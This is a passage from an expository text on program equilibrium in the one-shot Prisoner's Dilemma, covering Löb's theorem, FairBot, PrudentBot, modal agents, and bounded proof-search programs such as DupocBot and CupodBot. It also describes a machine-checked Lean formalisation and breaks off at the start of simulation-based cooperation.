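2. Since ψ says that φ follows from □ψ, combining these proofs would give a proof of φ. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
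3. By assumption, PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives PA ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is exactly what ψ says, so PA ⊢ ψ.
5. By checking, PA ⊢ □ψ.
6. Steps 3 and 5 give PA ⊢ φ.

The argument avoids an infinite regress because ψ is only a conditional. PA can prove ψ by deriving what would follow from a proof of ψ, without first establishing that such a proof exists. The resulting proof of ψ then satisfies the conditional's antecedent.

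Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain the proof in a similar way but admit that it may be unsatisfying, because ψ is hard to relate to the players. They conjecture that a more direct proof exists. It would begin "This proof is a proof of φ", infer □φ from that line, and then infer φ from the assumption. They leave open whether such a proof is possible.

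### Why two FairBots cooperate

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although most people expect them to defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes the usual argument for defection, then shows that it is wrong. In that argument, each program waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is instructed to take a "leap of faith", so it seems that both searches must fail. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what happens when the search has a length limit, and around 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

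If both players submit the same FairBot source code, one application of Löb's theorem is enough to show that they cooperate. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If φ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ φ. Barasz and colleagues also give a proof for two implementations, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, which may be written quite differently. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The symbol ∧ means "and".

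| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A) | If A has a proof, FairBot₂ finds it and cooperates. The same holds for B and FairBot₁. |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Follows from line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

Since PA proves both A and B, each search succeeds and both programs cooperate. Line 1 states only what each program would do if a proof existed, which PA can establish from their code. It does not assume that either program has found a proof, and neither has to take the other's cooperation on trust.

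The programs can be worded differently as long as PA can prove line 1. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with the earliest CliqueBots in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee in the notation of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other. FairBots written in these two ways would cooperate. Two players who submit FairBot therefore each get 2, however they word it. The players must still choose programs that can cooperate with each other. FairBot and CliqueBot, for example, defect against each other because CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

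Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems. They cooperate if both systems can prove everything that some common system proves, Löb's theorem holds in the common system, and the common system can prove that the other two prove everything it does. For example, one FairBot might use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but the programs cooperate because both systems contain PA.

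### Why FairBot is unexploitable

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true sentences, the opponent does cooperate in that case. FairBot then cannot be exploited, and two FairBots form a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) verifies the equilibrium by considering deviations in which Column keeps FairBot and Row submits some other program p′.

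- If p′ cooperates and PA can prove it, Column cooperates and Row gets 2, as before.
- If p′ cooperates but PA cannot prove it, Column defects and Row gets 0.
- If p′ defects, no proof that it cooperates exists, so Column defects and Row gets 1.

If Column submits FairBot, Row never gets more than 2. But unlike with CliqueBot, Row can deviate in some ways without lowering its payoff. For example, Row could submit always-cooperate and still get 2, although Column would then do better by replacing FairBot with always-defect.

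Lin and colleagues assume only that the formal system is consistent, but this doesn't always prevent a FairBot from cooperating with a defector. It does when the opponent halts and outputs D, because the system can prove that output by retracing the computation and so cannot also prove that the output is C. However, a program that never halts also counts as defecting, and a consistent system can prove something false about such a program. For example, a FairBot could search for proofs in PA plus the assumption that PA is inconsistent. If PA is in fact consistent, this assumption is false but leads to no contradiction. Its opponent could be a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and cooperates if it finds one. The FairBot's system proves that the search will succeed, so the FairBot cooperates. The opponent searches forever, which counts as defecting, and the FairBot gets 0.

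FairBot's search also runs forever when no proof exists, for instance against a program that always defects. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic. An agent cooperates if its formula is true of the opponent's code and defects if it is false, so no program has to finish running. A program that must halt can instead limit the length of the proofs it checks, as DupocBot does.

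### Why the programs must look for proof of cooperation

The rule "cooperate if and only if the other cooperates" treats cooperation and defection symmetrically, but FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and can defect without one. Barasz and colleagues attribute the choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection to this "positive criterion for action".

A program could follow the opposite rule, defecting if it can prove that its opponent defects against it and otherwise cooperating. If A and B now stand for the statements that the two programs defect, every line of the proof in the table still holds, so both defect. Critch and colleagues prove this for programs with a limit on proof length. Many of their readers expected these programs, which cooperate by default and never defect against an opponent that cooperates, to reach cooperation more easily than FairBots do.

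Duclaux and colleagues describe the symmetry behind this result. In the formal system they use, swapping the labels C and D throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The proof does not mention payoffs, so it establishes whichever act the programs perform when they find a proof. Establishing the other act would require showing that no proof exists. PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so such a proof would also prove PA's own consistency, which PA cannot do.

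Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions might cooperate in a similar way. Suppose two institutions each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. Representatives inspect each other's rules and personnel, then sign a "cooperative affidavit" predicting that both institutions will cooperate. Members of each institution read it, conclude that the other will cooperate, and then follow their own policy by cooperating too. The affidavit is not a contract and adds no penalty for defecting. Unlike a FairBot, the members could understand the argument and still not trust the prediction, in which case neither policy would take effect.

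### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with always-cooperate and gets 2, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect and designed *PrudentBot* to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates if both of the following hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against always-defect.

PrudentBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as it does FairBot. FairBot meets the second condition, but a program that always cooperates does not, so PrudentBot defects against that program.

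PrudentBot needs a stronger system than PA to verify that FairBot defects against always-defect. FairBot defects because it finds no PA proof that always-defect cooperates. PA can prove that always-defect defects, so such a proof would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it can prove that the search fails and FairBot defects. PA cannot prove this, because there is no statement that PA can prove to be unprovable in PA. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

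With the stronger test, the argument for two FairBots also works for PrudentBot and FairBot. FairBot passes the test, and PA can verify that the required proof in PA+1 exists, since this only involves checking a finite text. PA can therefore prove that PrudentBot cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with it. By definition, FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that PrudentBot cooperates with it, so Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation. The same argument works for two PrudentBots, because PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against always-defect.

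The following table gives Row's payoff for each pair of programs.

| Row's program | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Always-cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Among these four programs, PrudentBot does at least as well as any other against every opponent. Switching to always-cooperate, one of the deviations that don't lower a player's payoff against FairBot, lowers it from 2 to 0 against PrudentBot.

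### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

Barasz and colleagues argue that FairBot's cooperation with an opponent that always cooperates can seem virtuous because we think of the opponent as a person. They give the example of someone with a cold, who would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make its host ill enough to go to hospital, where it might cause an outbreak. It is very unlikely to do so whatever its host does. With suitable payoffs, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. For the person, cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting friends to repay the virus for not mutating, which nobody feels obliged to do.

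Many things that affect us can be described as unconditional cooperators in this way, and we usually pursue our own goals without considering theirs. One objection is that the virus is a poor stand-in for a trusting person, because nobody cares about a virus's welfare, whereas many people would be reluctant to exploit someone who cooperated with everyone. Barasz and colleagues partly grant this. They write that if we cared about viruses nearly as much as about our friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They also say that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

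The payoffs already include any sympathy for the opponent, so the only argument for exploitation is that it gives a payoff of 3 instead of 2. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks fairness requires returning a favour even when doing so is worse for everything they care about.

Even without sympathy for unconditional cooperators, there is a practical objection to exploiting them. Other programs can base their moves on how an opponent treats always-cooperate, just as PrudentBot takes into account how its opponent treats always-defect. For example, a program might cooperate only with opponents that PA can prove cooperate with always-cooperate. This program and FairBot cooperate with each other, so FairBot gets 2. PrudentBot gets only 1, because the program defects against it. Whether exploiting unconditional cooperators raises a program's overall payoff therefore depends on which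 other programs one expects it to meet.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*, after modal logic, the branch of logic that studies operators such as □. A modal agent's act depends only on which statements about its opponent's acts have proofs. Let p be the statement that the opponent cooperates with the agent, and let q be the statement that the opponent cooperates with always-defect. Then, writing ⊥ for a contradiction and ¬ for "not",

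- FairBot cooperates if and only if □p;
- PrudentBot cooperates if and only if □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q).

Here ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, so the second part of PrudentBot's formula means that PA+1 proves ¬q. A modal agent's formula may refer to how its opponent treats any fixed list of simpler modal agents, but only inside a □. An agent with no such list, such as FairBot, has *rank* 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to always-defect.

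Because every statement about the opponent is inside a □, a match between two modal agents always has exactly one outcome. One can find it by calculating their acts in stages, numbered from 0. At each stage, □φ counts as true if φ was true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so everything counts as provable there, as it would if PA were inconsistent. A statement counts as provable in PA+1 if it was true at every earlier stage, ignoring stage 0. The acts eventually stop changing, and the agents perform these final acts.

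| Match | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Two programs that defect only on proof of defection | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot and always-defect | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and always-cooperate | C, C | C, C | D, C |
| PrudentBot with both conditions in PA, and FairBot | C, C | D, C | D, D |

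The first two rows show again why the programs must look for proof of cooperation. At stage 0, every search counts as successful, so FairBots begin by cooperating and the programs with the opposite rule begin by defecting. In both cases, the acts at each stage lead to the same acts at the next. The last row shows that PrudentBot goes wrong when it uses only PA, because FairBot cooperates with always-defect at stage 0 and this weaker PrudentBot cannot disregard that stage.

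LaVictoire and colleagues describe a computer program that calculates such outcomes efficiently, although the agents themselves would have to search through infinitely many possible proofs. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Berns (2026) has since formalised modal agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### Behaviour, not wording

Any modal agent treats two opponents the same way if PA proves that they act alike towards every agent. The agent's formula contains only statements about the opponent's acts, and PA proves that the corresponding statements about the two opponents are equivalent, so it proves one exactly when it proves the other. An extra space in an opponent's code or a different programming language therefore makes no difference. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its own text but not with an equivalent program that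 has a different text.

No general test can decide whether two programs are equivalent, but modal agents do not need one because they only look for proofs about particular actions. They may still treat two opponents with the same behavior differently if Peano Arithmetic (PA) cannot prove that the behavior is the same.

PrudentBot refers to always-defect because it can tell FairBot from always-cooperate only by considering how they treat a third program. A modal agent of rank 0 can use only statements about how the opponent treats it. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that the agent cooperates with always-cooperate. Always-cooperate provably cooperates with the agent, and if the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates back. The agent's formula therefore has the same input in both cases and produces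 the same act.

### No program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot does best among the four programs in the table, but in the full program game no program X can get the highest possible payoff against every opponent. For instance, one opponent cooperates with every program except X. That opponent has to recognise X by its text, which modal agents cannot do, but Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding a best program even among modal agents.

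Modal agents can also punish or reward each other arbitrarily. *TrollBot* cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with always-defect. Always-cooperate gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get only 1 because they sensibly defect against always-defect. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other, so an opponent can penalise an agent even for playing well.

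*JustBot* shows that restricting the class of opponents can hide a weakness. It cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, regardless of how the opponent plays against JustBot itself. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can therefore exploit JustBot and get 3. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents respond only to an opponent's behaviour, and JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot.

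Each modal agent's limited predictive power remains an obstacle. *WaitFairBot* comes in versions numbered by K. In the stage calculation, version K defects at every stage up to K whatever its opponent does, just as always-defect would. After that, it cooperates only if the opponent has been cooperating from stage K onwards. Any modal agent that defects against always-defect settles on defecting at some stage, so for large enough K, it is already defecting against WaitFairBot at stage K, and WaitFairBot never cooperates with it. A version of FairBot that uses a stronger formal system can cooperate with WaitFairBot for a given K, but it too fails to cooperate when K is large enough.

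Barasz and colleagues leave open the possibility of a weaker definition of the best program. They think PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet, since programs like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. They admit that they don't know how to formalize this judgement about which opponents are likely.

### How far the authors take the result

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer: "In a word, no, not yet." Their setting is artificial because the players exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even agents with limited searches might need impractically long computations. People can read each other, but only in a way that slightly resembles reading code. Governments and corporations may be closer to the model,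 but Barasz and colleagues don't think the theorems would apply to them straightforwardly. They claim to have shown only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

It is also unclear how much of the theory applies to programs with limited resources. Barasz and colleagues write that all their theorems hold for such programs with the right parameters, but Critch and colleagues are less sure that existing results in logic are enough to prove this for every modal agent. PrudentBot's test against always-defect is particularly difficult because it requires a proof that another search fails. PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system for this test, but Duclaux and colleagues explain that a program with a limit on proof length cannot do that and can only use a higher limit.

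In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation is the natural outcome for two similar players to aim for. Other games have several such outcomes. In those games, the counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn the original game into a coordination or bargaining problem but don't determine which outcome to choose. With more than two players, coalitions also matter. For example, three agents might have to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the same division. Barasz and colleagues find it harder to imagine these three agreeing on a division than two agents agreeing to cooperate, when the agents in both cases can read each other's code.

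## Proof search with limited resources

*DupocBot*, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit on proof length, so it always halts. DupocBot(k) checks every text of at most k characters. It cooperates if one of them is a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable if its proof system is sound.

The limit on proof length breaks the argument that two FairBots cooperate. That argument assumes that FairBot finds any proof that exists, but DupocBot(k) finds only proofs of at most k characters, and Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee one that short. The proof would also be about a program that searches all texts of up to k characters. If the proof had to retrace that search, it would be far longer than k characters, because the number of such texts grows exponentially with k. Raising k would not help, because the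 search would also get longer.

### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Andrew Critch removed this obstacle in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □[n] φ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters". Critch counts characters because a proof of three lines could still contain a line too long for any computer to store. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)", and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that a computer can calculate from k. The theorem is:

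If the proof system proves that □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k) for every k, then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The system can express every computable function, as Peano Arithmetic can.
- It writes the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof has to write out a long expression only once.
- The limit f(k) grows fast enough to leave room for checking proofs inside the system. Let E(n) be the number of characters that the system needs to prove that a given proof of n characters exists. Then f(k) must eventually exceed E(n) when n is any fixed multiple of log k.

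Critch estimates that E(n) is roughly proportional to n for practical proof software. In that case, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k. DupocBot's limit, f(k) = k, grows much faster.

The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. Let g(k) be a function that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). If f(k) = k and E(n) is proportional to n, g(k) = √k works. Let ψ(k) be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

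1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The system can prove that this proof exists in at most E(g(k)) characters.
2. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of p(k). For large k, it has fewer than f(k) characters.
3. By assumption, p(k) is then true. The system has therefore proved that p(k) holds if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, and this is what ψ(k) says.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are a single proof that covers every large k at once, so its length doesn't depend on k. To get a proof of ψ(k) for one particular k, it is enough to add a few lines that mention k, which takes about log k more characters.
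5. For large k, the resulting proof has fewer than g(k) characters. The condition in ψ(k) therefore holds, and p(k) follows.

Step 4 is why a proof about a long search can be short. If k is a trillion, the added lines must contain a number with 40 binary digits, but they don't have to list every text of up to a trillion characters.

For two copies of DupocBot(k), let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate. The system can prove this implication, which is the theorem's premise, so the two programs cooperate for every large enough k. Each player gets 2, and because DupocBot is unexploitable, neither can gain by submitting a different program.

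Critch regards this result as a challenge to causal decision theory. No program can get 3 against DupocBot, because nobody can prove from a defecting program's code that it cooperates. But if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their acts at the same moment, neither output affects the other, so it seems that either program could gain 1 by printing D. As with CliqueBot, a causal decision theorist can accept that no program gets 3 when choosing which program to submit. The disagreement concerns only a program that has already been read and treats its output as a fresh choice.

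### How large the limit must be

The theorem shows that a threshold exists without giving its value. Duclaux and colleagues replace Critch's estimate of E(n) with a proof for one particular system, in which E(n) is at most a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the theorem because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k eventually falls below k, though k may have to be very large. Ignoring constants, the 16th power of log₂ k stays below k only from about k = 3.5 × 10³² onwards. The true threshold could be much lower, but this bound does not guarantee that a real computer could reach it.

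Search time is a separate problem, because a program that tries texts in alphabetical order needs time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs first try the proof that DupocBots cooperate, they stop within a fraction of a second. This shortcut works only for opponents the programmer anticipated, and programs that must handle many kinds of code would need general methods for guiding the search. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with such methods could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and ask how much their code could differ.

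### Different limits and different code

Suppose a DupocBot with a limit of 10,000 characters meets a DupocBot whose limit is a number with a million digits. Any proof about the second program has to contain that number, so the first program cannot find one and defects. Critch solves this by letting a program search longer proofs when its opponent has longer code.

Let G be an increasing function, and let ℓ be the length of the opponent's code. A program with limit k is *G-fair* if the system proves that the program cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that the opponent cooperates with it. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once both their limits exceed some threshold, even if their limits and code differ. If E(n) is proportional to n, then G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² grows fast enough.

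This solves the problem of the extra space for programs that halt. Two players can write their G-fair programs differently, but both programs must be G-fair according to the same proof system. Some G-fair programs can still be exploited. Always-cooperate, for example, is G-fair because it cooperates whether or not a proof exists.

DupocBot also defects against some opponents that cooperate with it, if their code is too complicated for it to find a proof of cooperation in time. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it rewards players for submitting programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. But a player whose program cooperates with DupocBot can still get 0.

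Critch and colleagues also describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 1/2, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With the payoffs used here, each player's expected payoff is 1 + q, or 1.9 when q is 0.9. The two copies are still in equilibrium, because a replacement that cooperated more often would earn its owner less, and one that provably cooperated less often than q would meet defection.

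### CupodBot

*CupodBot* follows the opposite rule, "cooperate unless proof of defection". It defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates and gets 0 if k is 10, because no proof is that short. If k is a billion, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof, defects, and gets 1.

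CupodBot never exploits anyone, since it defects only after proving that its opponent defects too. But two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, as do the versions with unlimited proof search. Critch and colleagues describe several ways of thinking about the match that suggest they would cooperate.

We cannot predict what two CupodBots will do by working up from smaller search limits, as one might analyse a repeated game by starting from the last round. CupodBot(k) reasons about an opponent with limit k, so what programs with smaller limits would do is irrelevant. There is a definite answer, even though cooperation and defection both look consistent. Both programs are deterministic and halt, so each must output one act or the other. The most common approach is to picture an infinite regress of proofs about proofs. Both searches would then fail, and both CupodBots would cooperate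 by default. The same picture leads people to expect two FairBots to defect.

If there is a short proof that two CupodBots defect against each other, they find it and defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then shows that a short enough proof exists when k, the limit on proof length, is large.

Searching further therefore makes two CupodBots worse off. With a limit of 10 characters, neither finds a proof, so both cooperate and their owners get 2 each. If the limit is large enough, both defect and their owners get 1 each. Raising the limit has the opposite effect on two DupocBots.

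Critch and colleagues argue that two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they open their records to each other, each may come to expect defection and defect in response. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution adopt a policy like DupocBot's before it reveals its inner workings. The theorem supports this advice only if the institutions' members follow the policy and reason about each other much as the programs do.

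### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two programs meet, but they could not prove it. A natural argument for the conjecture is incomplete. The argument is that the programs are mirror images and so must act differently, and that DupocBot must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. But swapping C and D in a program's code doesn't swap them inside the software that checks its proofs, so a statement about cooperation might have a short proof while the corresponding statement about defection has only a longer one.

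Duclaux and colleagues repair the argument by designing a proof system in which the swap is exact. The system adds to Peano Arithmetic two symbols, one for each act, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument, which they call *transposition*, goes as follows.

1. Take any proof in this system and exchange the symbols for C and D throughout. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't contain these symbols, the rules of logic don't depend on them, and the system includes the extra axiom in both orders. The result is therefore a valid proof of the swapped sentence, with exactly the same length.
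2. A sentence normally refers to a program by its code number, which the exchange would leave unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues instead name each program with an expression that contains the two symbols. Exchanging the symbols turns the name of DupocBot(k) into the name of CupodBot(k), and the reverse.
3. The sentence "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot" therefore becomes "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". Either both sentences have proofs of at most k symbols, or neither does.
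4. DupocBot searches for a proof of the first sentence, and CupodBot for a proof of the other. If both searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. DupocBot would then have found a proof of something false, which is impossible because the system is sound.
5. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot's owner gets 3 and CupodBot's gets 0. Unlike the results based on Löb's theorem, this holds for every k. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both sentences are true, but neither has a proof within the programs' shared limit of k symbols, however large k is.

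The theorem applies to two programs with the same limit in this proof system. Critch and colleagues posed the problem for a broader class of proof systems. If a system always used 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, swapping the two numbers could change the length of a proof, and the argument would not work as it stands.

### Programs that test a conditional

DupocBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. One might prefer a program that bases its choice on how its opponent would respond if it cooperated. Critch and colleagues define *CIMCIC* ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), which cooperates if it can prove "If I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and otherwise defects. For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with a copy of itself and with DupocBot.

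Van der Hoek and colleagues considered a similar rule that requires a player to cooperate whenever the conditional is *true*. This rule has no coherent outcome against always-defect. CIMCIC avoids this problem by requiring a proof. If it found one against always-defect, it would cooperate and the conditional would be false, so a sound system has no such proof. CIMCIC therefore defects, which makes the conditional true because its first half is false, but CIMCIC cannot prove the conditional within its limit.

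The same feature of conditionals ruins *DIMCID*, "defect if my cooperation implies defection". This program defects if it can prove "If I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues meant it to forestall exploitation, and gave as an easy example that it and always-cooperate would both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong when k is large:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects.
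2. It follows in a few more lines that "DIMCID cooperates" is false, so that "If DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is true.
3. DIMCID finds this longer proof and defects.
4. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it does defect.

None of these steps depends on what the opponent does, so with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every program and scores 3 against always-cooperate. This also answers one of Critch and colleagues' open questions, which is how DupocBot and DIMCID play against each other. Both defect, because DupocBot cannot prove the false statement that DIMCID cooperates.

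A programmer who writes "if I cooperate" probably wants to know what would happen if the program cooperated, even when it won't. An ordinary logical conditional doesn't express this. Functional decision theory has a similar problem, since it relies on what would follow if a function had an output it does not have.

### A machine-checked version

Mistakes like the one about DIMCID are easy to make in arguments with so much self-reference. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their definitions and proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems, and took about two months. They designed the definitions and decided which statements to prove, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Roughly 96,000 lines prove the limit on the resources needed to check proofs, which Critch had only estimated.

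Lean checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so readers don't have to trust the AI agents. Readers still have to check that the definitions mean what they should. Ten definitions are essential, including those of proof length and of which act a program performs. The development also relies on an existing library of mathematical logic.

The Lean theorems establish what the programs would do if someone could run them to the end. Lean doesn't run matches between the programs because each search, though finite, would take far too long.

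### Proving that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues study twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with its own copy. They determine the outcome for 69 pairs. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether a program can find a short enough proof that some other search fails.

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called *AntiBot* to show that when a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails, there isn't always a proof of at most k symbols that it fails. AntiBot plays against a copy of itself and searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Finding a proof would make the proved sentence false, so a sound system contains no such proof. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects. If there were a proof of at most k symbols that the search fails, it could be extended, using AntiBot's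 code, into a proof that AntiBot defects. If the extended proof also fit within k symbols, the search would have found it and would not have failed.

*CupodTrollBot* defects if it can prove within k symbols that its opponent is exactly CupodBot(k), and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot because its proof search fails. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own limit of k symbols, that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

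It is easy to prove that DupocBot and CupodBot are different programs. But this doesn't show that CupodTrollBot's search for a proof that they are the same will fail, because a proof system that contained a contradiction would prove that too. DupocBot therefore needs a proof of at most k symbols that no proof of up to about k symbols leads to a contradiction. If it finds one, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects, and its owner gets 3 while CupodTrollBot's owner gets 0.

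Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". The system cannot prove its own consistency, but it can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every text of at most n symbols, though such a proof would be enormously long. Duclaux and colleagues use the name *bounded consistency problem* for the question of whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols, and they know of no answer. They cite a result by Friedman and Pudlák that any proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. If ε were 1/2, for example, a proof for n = 1,000,000 would need at least 1,000 symbols, so the result would not rule out a proof much shorter than a million symbols.

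For each of the nine undecided pairs, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if the relevant program finds its proof, the system can prove Con(n) in slightly more than n symbols. Showing that the search succeeds would therefore settle the bounded consistency problem. Even a small constant factor matters, because a program that stops at k symbols cannot use a proof of 2k symbols.

The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues also left open, has three possible outcomes. If CIMCIC can prove within k symbols that its own cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate. If it can't, but CupodBot can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Both searches raise the same question about consistency.

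A limit on proof length can stop PrudentBot from cooperating, even with its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that must find both of its proofs within k symbols. It still defects against always-cooperate, for a payoff of 3. But to cooperate with DupocBot, it must prove that DupocBot defects against always-defect, which requires proving that DupocBot finds no proof that always-defect cooperates. If no short enough proof of this exists, PrudentBot and DupocBot defect against each other, and so do two PrudentBots. DupocBot would then get 2 against its own copy, while PrudentBot would get only 1 against either bot. Without a limit on proof length, PrudentBot also gets 2.

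The original PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system for this test. Giving it a longer search instead creates a new difficulty for DupocBot, which would have to prove within its own, shorter limit that PrudentBot's search succeeds.

Critch and colleagues describe a game in which this difficulty could arise inside a single program. They add a third action, encroaching, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who encroaches on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with −2, while two players who both encroach get 0 each. A sensible program might cooperate if it can prove that both players will cooperate, defect if it can prove only that both will defect, and otherwise encroach. Proving that such a program defects requires first showing that its search for a proof of mutual cooperation fails. Critch and colleagues leave open how to build a version with limited proof searches that reaches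 mutual cooperation with DupocBot and mutual defection with a program that encroaches unless it proves defection.

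## Cooperation through simulation

A program that searches for proofs needs an opponent whose code is simple enough to prove things about. Cooper and colleagues point out that finding such proofs may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. Running a neural network is easier, so a program could instead *simulate* its opponent by running the opponent's code and looking at the output.

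The simplest program of this kind runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the output. It cooperates with always-cooperate and defects against always-defect. It would work well if Row had to submit first, because Column could read it and see that only a program that cooperates with it gets 2. But the players submit at the same time. If both submit this program, each run starts another and waits for its output, so neither program ever outputs an act. If failing to halt counts as defecting, each player gets 1.

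### ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ended this regress with a small change. His program, *ε-grounded FairBot*, works as follows:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
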